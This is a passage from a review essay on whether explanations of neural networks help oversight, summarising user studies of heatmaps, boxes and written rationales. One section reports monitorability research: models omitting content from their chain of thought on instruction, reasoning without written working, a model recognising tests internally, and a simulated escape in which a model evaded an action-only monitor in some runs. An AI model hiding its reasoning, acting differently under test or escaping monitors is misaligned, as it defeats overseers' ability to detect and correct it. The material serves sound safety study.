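Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. The newest networks appeared less interpretable than older ones, but they also differed in design and training, so the comparison does not show that extra size caused the decline. The experiment measured whether people could understand a unit and did not test whether they could find a fault.

Even if each unit stays equally easy to understand, a larger network takes more work to examine. At one minute per unit, a person could examine all 208 memory units in Koeppe and colleagues' network for the plastic material in about three and a half hours. A million units would take nearly two years without a break, and examining the interactions between units would take longer still. Zimmermann and colleagues hope that their data will help researchers automate the measurement of how easy units are to understand.

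Current language models are much larger than the plastic network, which has roughly 77,000 parameters. The Llama-3.1 model in the circuit tests has 8 billion, about 100,000 times as many. Developers of the leading commercial models generally do not publish their parameter counts.

The researchers also knew which history variable to look for in the plastic network, an advantage that did not come from the network's size. Language models have no short list of known quantities that should account for their activations. A larger plastic network would keep this advantage, one reason results from language models may be too pessimistic for mechanics.

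Larger networks do not always give worse results either. Researchers had more success looking for the carried 1 in Llama-3.1 than in the smaller Gemma-2, but those models came from different developers, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size either. For engineering networks, a simple experiment is still missing. Researchers could plant the same fault in networks of increasing size and measure how often people find it with and without explanations.

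### When a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning

Many language models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the easiest explanation to obtain, because the model produces it while working and anyone can read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could watch this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

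A language model that can do more work internally has less need to write it down, so its written reasoning may reveal less. In the same way, a person who can multiply 347 by 86 mentally may write only the answer, or leave out an important step. Someone who can't has to write down the intermediate results, so a teacher can see where a mistake occurred.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this change, and 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take the student about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra might therefore solve a 20-minute problem without any written working, whereas an earlier model had to write at least some.

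The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models omit things in ordinary use.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity before later training reason better without written steps. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Some changes in architecture had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could make it easier for a model to control its written reasoning.

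Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies, but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as developers scale up to more intelligent systems. This is some of the clearest evidence on whether networks remain explainable as their capacity grows, and it counts against the engineers' claim. However, the evidence concerns capability, which depends on data and training as well as the number of parameters. It also applies only to models that write out their reasoning, and a network that predicts stress does not.

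Monitoring a model's actions instead of its reasoning has also become harder. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

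In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that the loss of oversight is more serious because developers can't yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

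### Explanations in release decisions

Anthropic used interpretability evidence when assessing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Descriptions produced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool helped auditors diagnose safety-relevant behaviour. They also indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test when this did not appear in its output.

The tool was one of several in the audit, and the team checked what it found with independent methods. It served more like a heatmap that suggests a new test than like a certificate. If a model behaves well partly because its activations represent the situation as a test, its good test results are weaker evidence about how it will behave in service. The explanation therefore gave the auditors a reason to trust their other evidence less, whereas Koeppe and colleagues hoped that explanations would give engineers more confidence.

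OpenAI gives explanations a more formal role. It calls monitorability, or how easily a monitor can identify what a model is doing, a "core pillar" of its safety cases. Wang and colleagues note that the company has so far relied partly on written reasoning to achieve this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on monitorability, including an external evaluation by AISI.

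Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, points out that OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning to be less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI still deployed the newer model, which shows that a developer can move to a more capable model while one of its main explanations gets worse. The company weighed many other kinds of evidence, so the decision does not show that it gave monitorability little weight.

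Developers' research aims have also changed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to developing methods it can test on specific safety problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on models that detect when they are being evaluated. Activation steering, a simple method in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a network's activations and observe the effect, proved more useful in that work than more complex methods.

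Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team originally aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has focused more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as investigating incidents and inspecting activations for problems that do not appear in a model's written reasoning. A monitor that reads activations can be useful without explaining the whole network, and engineers can plant known faults to measure how many it misses.

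## Do explanations improve human decisions in engineering work?

An explanation that helps an auditor find faults may not help an operator decide whether to accept a single output. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same AI outputs and showing explanations to only one.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments of this kind. The first took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, with 48 workers who averaged nearly 14 years' experience. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, or about ten seconds per board. Of the 200 boards, 28 had a visible defect, such as a missing or faulty component.

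Every worker saw a photograph of a defect-free board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100 for the board under inspection. A score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly assigned group of 26 workers also saw a heatmap that marked where the defect seemed to be, while the other 22 did not.

In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Seven of the X-rays showed one. Again, everyone saw a score, and 52 also saw a heatmap. The workers made 9,600 assessments and the radiologists made 5,650.

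The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless items that people passed and the share of defective items that they caught. A worker who passed every board would be right 86 per cent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent.

| Average result | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
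|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

The heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points without slowing them down. The AI alone reached 95.6 per cent, and 19 of the 26 workers with heatmaps (73.1 per cent) did better. Workers with only the score did worse than the AI on average, largely because they overrode it when it was right.

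The AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. The rates in the table imply that an average worker overrode about 13 correct outputs and accepted 0.7 wrong ones without a heatmap, compared with about 3 and 0.2 with one. The heatmaps helped workers catch the AI's mistakes, but nearly all the gain came from fewer needless overrides. Nobody had told the workers how accurate the AI was. Telling them might also have prevented some of those overrides, though it would not have shown them which outputs were wrong.

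The radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps. Their balanced accuracy was higher with heatmaps because they wrongly flagged about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays, compared with about 14 without heatmaps. But they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong outputs with heatmaps. An engineer would want an explanation to have the opposite effect, though the difference may be due to chance because each radiologist saw only five wrong outputs.

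The average detection rates could also have been equal because two opposite effects cancelled out. The AI alone found five of the seven lesions. Heatmaps might have helped radiologists confirm those five while drawing their attention away from the two that the AI missed.

### Explaining the AI or pointing at the defect

The AI at Siemens used a standard formula to score how similar each photograph was to photographs of faultless boards, and the heatmap showed where they differed. The heatmap probably explained the score accurately, but the AI was not a neural network and had no learned weights to explain. The experiment therefore can't show that explaining a neural network helps people.

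The heatmap also showed workers where a suspected defect was, which is very useful to someone who has ten seconds to inspect a crowded circuit board. Senoner and colleagues argue, however, that for the AI, the heatmap contained no more information than the score.

When the researchers repeated the task with people recruited online, who had no knowledge of the product, heatmaps raised defect detection by 11.3 percentage points, about the same as the 11.0 points for factory workers. Balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points, slightly less than it had for the workers. The researchers had expected experts to benefit by comparing the explanation with their own knowledge of the product, but these results suggest that much of the benefit came from showing people where the defect was.

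A third group could have tested this directly. Its members would see a plain box around the suspected defect, drawn by a separate detector and not presented as an explanation. If the box helped as much as the heatmap, the benefit would come from showing the location. The difference might not matter to the factory, since people would catch more defects with either display, but it matters to an engineer who wants to justify a larger network, because a separate detector can help people find defects without providing any information about how the network works.

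The radiologists did use a neural network, a 121-layer model trained on more than 224,000 X-rays. The heatmaps came from GradCAM, one of the methods that passed the weight test described earlier. Senoner and colleagues compared them with heatmaps from two other methods on the eight X-rays where the AI reported a lesion, and found average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63, but such agreement is only weak evidence that the heatmaps are faithful.

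### Boxes in the wrong place

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) used a simulated chocolate factory to vary where the explanation pointed, which Senoner and colleagues had not done. In each of two laboratory experiments, 30 people looked at pictures of a mould with 81 chocolate bars and had up to five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each picture, a message showed whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

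The AI was not real. The researchers chose its answers and placed the boxes by hand, which let them control exactly when each was wrong. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, some of them easy to see. The second used only small fractures, which were the hardest to spot. In each pair of numbers below, the first is without boxes and the second is with them:

| Situation | Errors in first experiment (%) | Errors in second experiment (%) | Seconds per decision in second experiment |
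|---|---|---|---|
| AI correctly reports a fault, box on the fault | 19.3 / 5.0 | 32.7 / 1.9 | 3.2 / 1.2 |
| AI correctly reports a fault, box on an intact bar | 17.2 / 27.4 | 29.3 / 54.1 | 3.1 / 2.9 |
| AI misses a fault, no box | 23.3 / 25.9 | 43.1 / 50.9 | 3.2 / 3.0 |
| AI correctly reports no fault, no box | 1.9 / 1.1 | 2.8 / 2.2 | 3.7 / 3.5 |
| AI reports a fault that does not exist, box on an intact bar | 7.9 / 8.1 | 9.5 / 6.7 | 4.1 / 3.1 |

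Only the error differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. When the box was on the fault, people were much faster and more accurate. When it was on an intact bar, their error rate in the second experiment nearly doubled to over 50%.

Recordings of eye movements show how this happened. In the second experiment, when the box was misplaced, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds and looked at the real fault in 54 per cent of trials, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75 per cent without boxes. Many apparently checked the box, saw intact chocolate and rejected the AI's answer, which was correct. They would have made no error if they had ignored the box and accepted the answer.

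Across all trials, boxes cut the error rate from 14.3 to 8.7 per cent in the first experiment and from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent in the second. These averages depend on how often each situation occurred. Boxes were on the fault in nearly half of the trials and misplaced in only a tenth. If the five situations had been equally common, the error rate in the second experiment would have been about 23 per cent with or without boxes.

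Boxes could still greatly reduce missed faults if the system rarely misplaced them. Suppose an AI correctly reports faults in 100 moulds and puts the box on the fault in 95 of them. At the error rates from the second experiment, people would miss about 4.5 of the faults, compared with about 32 without boxes. Most of the remaining misses would come from the five moulds with misplaced boxes.

The real number could be higher. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research on visual cues in tasks such as luggage screening. It found that people rely more on reliable cues and therefore make more mistakes when one is wrong. People may likewise find it harder to notice the rare failures of a more accurate system.

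The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, and two thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than in most inspection work. The boxes were placed by hand and did not explain a real AI, so Müller and colleagues suggest that sceptical readers treat the work as a study of visual cues. It is still useful to compare with the Siemens experiment, where workers may also have used the heatmap mainly as a cue.

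### What controllers preferred and what they did

Air traffic control is closer to the safety-critical systems at issue here. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested heatmaps with 11 experts and 10 students at a French civil aviation school. Most of the experts were instructors, and the students were about to start work at a control centre. The tests used a realistic simulator in which an AI proposed ways to keep aircraft apart.

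This AI was not a neural network either. It was a genetic algorithm, which begins with many possible sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the better ones, combines and alters them, and repeats the process. It favours short paths, few changes of direction and no conflicts between aircraft. Everyone used two displays:

- **Black box.** This showed the recommended paths, the instructions to give each aircraft, and the smallest distance between aircraft.
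- **Heatmap.** This also showed the alternatives that the algorithm had explored. Green areas marked changes that kept aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red areas marked changes that did not.

The heatmap therefore gave controllers extra information about safe and unsafe routes, which could be useful even to someone who ignored the recommendation.

With the heatmap, participants had a lower mental workload, measured from electrical activity in the brain, and were more willing to use the system. The evidence for both effects is weak. Cartocci and colleagues tested four main outcomes, and a common correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, but the p-values for these two effects were 0.034 and 0.048. The heatmap had no clear effect on how much participants thought the tool would improve their work.

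The experiment did not measure how quickly or accurately participants resolved conflicts, or how many errors they made. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether the benefits would carry over to performance. A controller who is willing to use a system may still accept its wrong advice. Workload may have been lower because the heatmap made the advice easier to check, or because it led people to check it less. In the chocolate experiments, people who saw a misplaced box searched less and missed more faults.

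In interviews, experts ultimately preferred the black-box display, which was simpler and closer to their existing tools. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information, and participants generally thought it more valuable for training and planning than for live traffic. Cartocci and colleagues also cite Fennedy and colleagues, who found that controllers mainly need explanations when they disagree with the AI or have to document a decision. When they agree with it, an explanation may only add to their workload. This favours explanations that controllers can call up on demand.

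Of these experiments, only the one with radiologists used explanations of a neural network, and none compared networks of different sizes. They can show whether a display helps people, but not whether a more powerful network would be safer with an explanation.

### The average effect across studies

Larger reviews suggest that the gains at Siemens were unusual. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) examined 68 user studies of saliency maps (attribution heatmaps). The maps sometimes helped, but often had no effect or made performance worse. They helped less often in tasks that focused on the image than in tasks that focused on the AI, which is discouraging for inspectors, whose work focuses on the image. The results depended heavily on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanation method.

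In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies involved classification, with decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag expressed each effect as the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary.

People who received AI outputs and explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but that figure includes the benefit of the AI itself. When both groups had the AI, adding explanations improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16).

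Within each group at Siemens, the workers' balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would equal roughly 0.7 percentage points. On Haag's scale, the gain at Siemens was about 1.0, and the radiologists' gain was about 0.5.

Studies with better methods tended to find smaller effects:

| Studies comparing AI with and without explanations | Average effect of explanations |
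|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Attribution | 0.11 |
| Explanation by similar examples | 0.07 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 |

The most common concern about bias was that researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups or had not checked that the groups were similar at the start. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the average effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

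Explanations could still have a larger effect in some settings, despite the small average. In the comparison of AI with and without explanations, about half of the variation between results was beyond what sampling error would produce. Without five unusual results, that share fell to 15 per cent, but the average effect barely changed, at 0.10. In the comparison with people who had no help, the share was 86 per cent, so those results depended much more on the task and the system.

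Haag could not test some of the factors that matter most to an engineer, such as the AI's accuracy and whether the explanations were correct, because too few studies reported them or they varied too little. The chocolate experiments show why this is a problem, since a large benefit from well-placed boxes and a large harm from misplaced ones can average out to almost nothing when a study combines them.

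The meta-analysis also excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as they did in the chocolate and air traffic studies. It covered only accuracy, so it would not count the time the boxes saved. Faster inspection with the same number of errors would benefit a factory.

### How the measure changes the verdict

Accuracy combines mistakes with very different consequences, so some researchers measure reliance separately. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they found three competing ways to do this. The traditional view compares the AI's output with the final decision. The appropriateness view looks only at cases where the AI and the person's first judgement differ, and asks whether the person chose the right one. The dominance view asks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. The three views can give the same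 behaviour different names:

| First judgement | AI output | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
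| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |

In the second row, the AI corrects a person's mistake. This counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view and as a beneficial form of overreliance under the dominance view. Anyone comparing overreliance figures from different studies therefore has to check what counted as overreliance in each.

The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose an operator makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 90 times. Before seeing the AI's output, the operator is right in 80 of those 90 cases and in five of the ten cases where the AI is wrong. An explanation then makes the operator more willing to follow the AI:

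| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final decisions | 89 of 100 | 91 of 100 | Better |
| Wrong AI outputs accepted | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Worse |
| Operator's mistakes corrected by a right AI | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Better |
| Operator's right judgements kept when the AI was wrong | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Worse |

A study that reported only accuracy would recommend the explanation. A safety engineer who worried about a rare, dangerous AI failure might reject it.

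The radiology experiment showed a milder version of this pattern. With heatmaps, balanced accuracy rose, but radiologists accepted 49.2 per cent of the wrong outputs, up from 42.3 per cent without them. Over 50 X-rays, an average radiologist made about 4.4 fewer needless overrides and accepted about 0.35 more wrong outputs. The heatmaps would therefore do more harm than good if an accepted error did more than about 13 times as much harm as a needless override. That may not have been the case for these radiologists, since they found the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps. In a system where an accepted error could cause a collision, the ratio could easily be higher than 13.

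None of the three views fully describes the errors with the misplaced boxes in the chocolate factory. The traditional view would count them as underreliance because people rejected a correct output, but people did so because they relied too much on a wrong explanation. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues that records separately whether the AI's output and its explanation are correct. An engineer who tests an explanation display needs to record both.

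Some measures also change the task. To find out whether the AI corrected a person's mistake, researchers need that person's first judgement, so in 20 of the 22 experiments people decided, saw the AI's output and then decided again. At Siemens, workers saw the score and the photograph together, as they might on a real production line. A controller with little time may not be able to decide twice. People who have already committed to an answer may also treat advice differently, so results from two-step experiments may not apply to jobs in which people decide only once.

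### Errors too rare to measure

Researchers can measure overreliance only when the AI is wrong, so it becomes harder to measure as systems make fewer errors. Suppose operators accept 20 per cent of wrong outputs when given no explanation and 10 per cent when given one. Even if all the decisions were independent, a trial would need about 200 decisions on wrong outputs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

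The AI at Siemens was wrong about 2.5 per cent of the boards, so each group would have to make about 8,000 assessments. The two groups made 4,400 and 5,200. If a more powerful network were wrong about one board in a thousand, each group would need about 200,000.

Researchers can plant errors, as Müller and colleagues did when they made the AI or its box wrong in three trials out of ten. But people who often see a system fail are likely to check it more carefully than people who have not seen it fail for months. A short study with many planted errors could make operators look more careful than they would be in service. A more realistic study would plant a few errors among months of ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop any accepted error from causing harm.

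## When explanations mislead the people who use them

Suppose an operator makes 1,000 two-way decisions with an AI that is right in 950 of them. Without an explanation, the operator accepts 90 per cent of the right outputs and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. With an explanation, these rates rise to 96 and 70 per cent. In a two-way decision, overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer, so the results are:

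| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 855 | 912 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 20 | 15 |
| **Correct final decisions** | **875** | **927** |
| Right outputs overridden | 95 | 38 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 | 35 |

The operator makes 52 more correct decisions but accepts five more errors. That is an improvement if both kinds of mistake are about equally harmful, but in a safety-critical system the harm from the five extra errors can easily outweigh the gain.

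The same change in behaviour looks better on average as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is right with probability a, the share of correct decisions changes by

0.06a − 0.10(1 − a)

which is positive whenever a is above 62.5 per cent. With an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time, the explanation costs four correct decisions in every 1,000. With one that is right 99 per cent of the time, it adds 58, although the operator is just as bad at catching errors. A developer who moves to a larger and more accurate network may therefore see the measured benefit of explanations grow for reasons that have nothing to do with better oversight.

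### Right and wrong outputs both gain acceptance

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 adverts with photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right about three quarters of the cars. Independent car experts had decided the correct answers. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation. Separately, half saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This made four groups of 60:

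| Result | Overall advice | Overall advice, explained | Advice in parts | Advice in parts, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 66.9% |
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 71.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 40.0% | 36.3% | 35.4% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points for people who also saw its parts. Mishra and colleagues call this share "appropriate reliance", but it rose because people followed advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Across all four groups, people with explanations followed 74.6 per cent of the right advice, compared with 69.9 per cent without. They overrode 37.7 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0 per cent without.

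The drop in overriding could be due to chance, so the experiment does not prove that explanations made overreliance worse. But people could improve their scores just by agreeing with the model more often. Someone who followed all of its advice would have been right about 75 per cent of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

Showing the advice in parts was more clearly harmful. When the photographs and the specifications led to the same conclusion, showing both conclusions reduced how often people overrode wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the adverts so that the advice was no more likely to be right when the two conclusions agreed. Both conclusions also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake. An operator who sees two matching explanations of one network may likewise mistake them for independent confirmation.

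*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern when neural networks helped people classify beer reviews, classify book reviews or answer law school admission questions. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone who had help from a network saw its answer and confidence, so the study measured what an explanation added. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent with the network's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation.

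That flat average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the network's answer made people more accurate when the network was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants had good reason to be careful because they earned more for correct answers, and those judging reviews could not reach the top bonuses by following the network blindly.

### Explanations that do not describe the network

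The explanations for the law questions were unfaithful by design, as none of them described how the network had chosen its answer. Bansal and colleagues found no automatic method that produced reasonable explanations, so they shortened a preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone. A good writer can produce such an argument for any of the four choices, so the argument is no evidence that the network chose correctly. Yet people followed the network's mistakes more often when they read these explanations.

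For the reviews, the researchers compared two sources of explanation. One was LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered versions of the text and highlights the most influential words. The other was a member of the research team, who picked out convincing phrases by hand. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. This result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that user trials may not measure faithfulness at all.

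### Explanations that give no way to check the answer

An explanation can also describe a network correctly and still leave the user unable to judge its output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They first diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw heatmaps.

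| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With heatmaps, clinicians recovered about two of the 11 points they lost when using the biased model, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

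The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. For one patient who did not have pneumonia, the model's heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. Despite this warning of the model's bias, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia.

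To benefit from that heatmap, a clinician had to notice the bright bones, work out that the model was responding to age, and then diagnose the patient without the model's help. The heatmap helped with the first step and perhaps the second, but it provided no evidence about the patient's lungs.

Mishra and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their results. Their explanations showed people how the system had reached its advice but gave no new evidence about the car.

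### Fluent text that supports a wrong answer

Language models make it easy to attach a well-written justification to any output. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify both the right and the wrong answer to each question. Some answers also came with links to sources.

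| How often people agreed with the assistant | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The rates are therefore higher than an engineer should expect in ordinary work, but the comparison between columns still holds. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

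Participants could not tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated explanations of right answers 5.52 on average and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also made people less curious. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65 per cent wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28 per cent when it included one.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and people relied on those less. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, along with population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. A better language model would presumably produce fewer contradictions, so people would lose a useful warning unless the model also gave fewer wrong answers.

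In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with help from GPT-4, which was right 80 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 was wrong, the trained tutors gave the same wrong answer in 66 per cent of cases if they saw only its verdict, and in 75 per cent if they also saw its written reasoning. For the other participants, the figures were 76 and 80 per cent. These rates overstate GPT-4's influence, because both groups chose the wrong answer in just over half of the same kind of cases without any AI. But written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's message did not. Neither had a significant effect on overall accuracy.

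Explanations may also mislead experts with more at stake. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. A language model's written rationales could make its recommendations more persuasive without making the evaluators' decisions more accurate.

### Too little time to read

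None of these experiments compared people under a tight deadline with people who had plenty of time, so the evidence on time pressure is indirect. In the tutoring experiment, tutors took about 6 seconds per decision when they saw only GPT-4's verdict and about 10 when they also saw its reasoning. An operator with 7 seconds could therefore read the verdict but probably not the reasoning.

An unread explanation may still affect the decision. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 people wrote that they had rejected answers because no explanation came with them, and several found answers more credible simply because the answers listed sources. People who distrust an answer without an explanation may also trust one more because it has an explanation, even if they haven't read it. The simulated chocolate factory task had a deadline, but there was no slower version for comparison, so the deadline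 may not have caused the mistakes.

### Errors that are rare and unexpected

In the four experiments of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018), several thousand people estimated the prices of flats with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula. The explanation could not have been unfaithful, because it was the model itself. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, one version of the formula used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used eight features.

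Both versions added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms the flat had. After ten ordinary flats, the researchers showed people two odd ones. The second had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. For the first odd flat, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

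People who saw the two-feature formula understood it, since they were the best at guessing what it would predict. But the formula seems to have drawn their attention away from the flat. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some people a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People also corrected the mistakes better in the third experiment, where they estimated each price themselves before they saw the model.

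This result complicates Rudin's case for readable models, but mainly for operators. A developer who studied the formula could see that it ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms and forbid its use on flats where that ratio is unusual. The warning note helped operators in the same way as a run-time monitor, and software can generate such a warning by comparing an input with the training data, without explaining the model.

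Bansal and colleagues' work shows why a network's own confidence is not enough to trigger such a warning. They tried a display that gave arguments for the two most likely answers when the network was unsure, but only for the top answer when it was confident. People became less willing to follow the network when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not improve. For each kind of review, the network was confident about 25 examples and wrong about one of them. In that case the display argued only for the wrong answer, so nothing on the screen would have prompted a person to question it.

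### When an explanation makes checking easier

Defenders of explanations can reply that, in these studies, checking the explanation was hardly easier than doing the task itself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

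Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some versions, a highlighted line showed its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

- **Size of the maze.** In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the line had no clear effect on overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers.
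- **Form of the explanation.** Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", were hard to follow and did no better than giving no explanation.
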